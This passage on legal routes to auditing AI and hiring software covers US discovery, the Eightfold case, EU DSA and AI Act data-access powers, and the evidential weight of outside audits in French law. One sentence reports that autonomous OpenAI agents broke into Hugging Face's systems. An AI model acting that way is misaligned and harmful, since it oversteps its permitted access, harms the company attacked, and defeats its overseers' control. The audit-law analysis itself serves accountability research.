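Rejected applicants know their own results but not how the software treated everyone else. Once a US case gets past the motion to dismiss, the claimants can usually demand relevant records from the other side, which may let them compare selection rates across groups.

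In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, the claimants argue that Eightfold's scores for job applicants are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should be told about them and able to challenge them. If the claimants win, applicants could learn more about the information behind a score without first proving a disparity between groups.

### Access to data in the European Union

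European law gives some researchers access to company data without a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits and gives researchers special access, as Cen and Alur note. Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also order a company to share data with researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on October 29, 2025.

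The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a study of whether a service gives worse results to one ethnic group could qualify. Access to the company's logs might let the researchers separate a composition effect, in which groups send different kinds of requests, from unequal answers to similar requests.

These duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A hosted chatbot isn't automatically either of these, but one that searches the web might count as a search engine, and one built into a designated social network might come under that network's duties. A company that only sells other businesses API access to its model would normally fall outside the Act.

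The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies more directly to hosted models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents aren't enough. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these powers. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but Article 92 doesn't give other researchers a right of access.

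The United States has no comparable general right to inspect a hosted model. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they could examine only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

### An outside audit as evidence

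Auditors without a right of access have to collect their own evidence, and a court may not accept it. Le Merrer and colleagues, writing mainly about French civil law, distinguish between whether a judge will admit an audit and how much weight the judge will give it.

Le Merrer and colleagues call an audit that checks outputs against a precise rule a "Bobby" audit, after a police constable on patrol. For example, an auditor could check whether a flight-booking site that promises to list the cheapest flights first does so. One counterexample proves a breach, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the search. The researchers therefore expect a judge to give the counterexample the same weight as evidence collected by hand.

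In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor sends many queries, builds an approximate model of the system from the answers, and draws conclusions from the model. Le Merrer and colleagues put Chen and colleagues' Uber study in this category because it used regressions to predict surge prices. A company can always argue that the approximation is wrong. When Le Merrer and colleagues wrote, no court had decided how much weight to give such evidence, and they thought it was better suited to informing the public.

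A test that changes only a person's race is closer to the first kind, and Le Merrer and colleagues compare it to sending testers to the door of a nightclub. But a chatbot may give different answers by chance when a judge repeats the test, so the auditor should submit the saved replies from many repetitions. For a comparison between groups, the auditor also needs a legal standard for how large a gap is too large, and Local Law 144 doesn't supply one.

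A judge may reject even a sound audit if the auditor broke the law or a contract to carry it out. French courts can make exceptions when the breach was necessary to prove the claim and proportionate to what was at stake. The breach is harder to defend as necessary if the auditor could have used a less intrusive method. Invented inputs avoid many of the problems of using real people's data, but sending them automatically may still breach a service's terms, such as YouTube's, which prohibit most automated access.

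The auditor may face legal action over such a breach whatever the audit finds. A regulator using its legal powers avoids most of this risk, as does an auditor who has the company's permission. Independent researchers usually have neither legal powers nor permission. In France, they may also be unable to bring a case themselves, because claimants must have a personal stake in the outcome. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so it generally doesn't cover an outsider who discovers wrongdoing by querying a public service.
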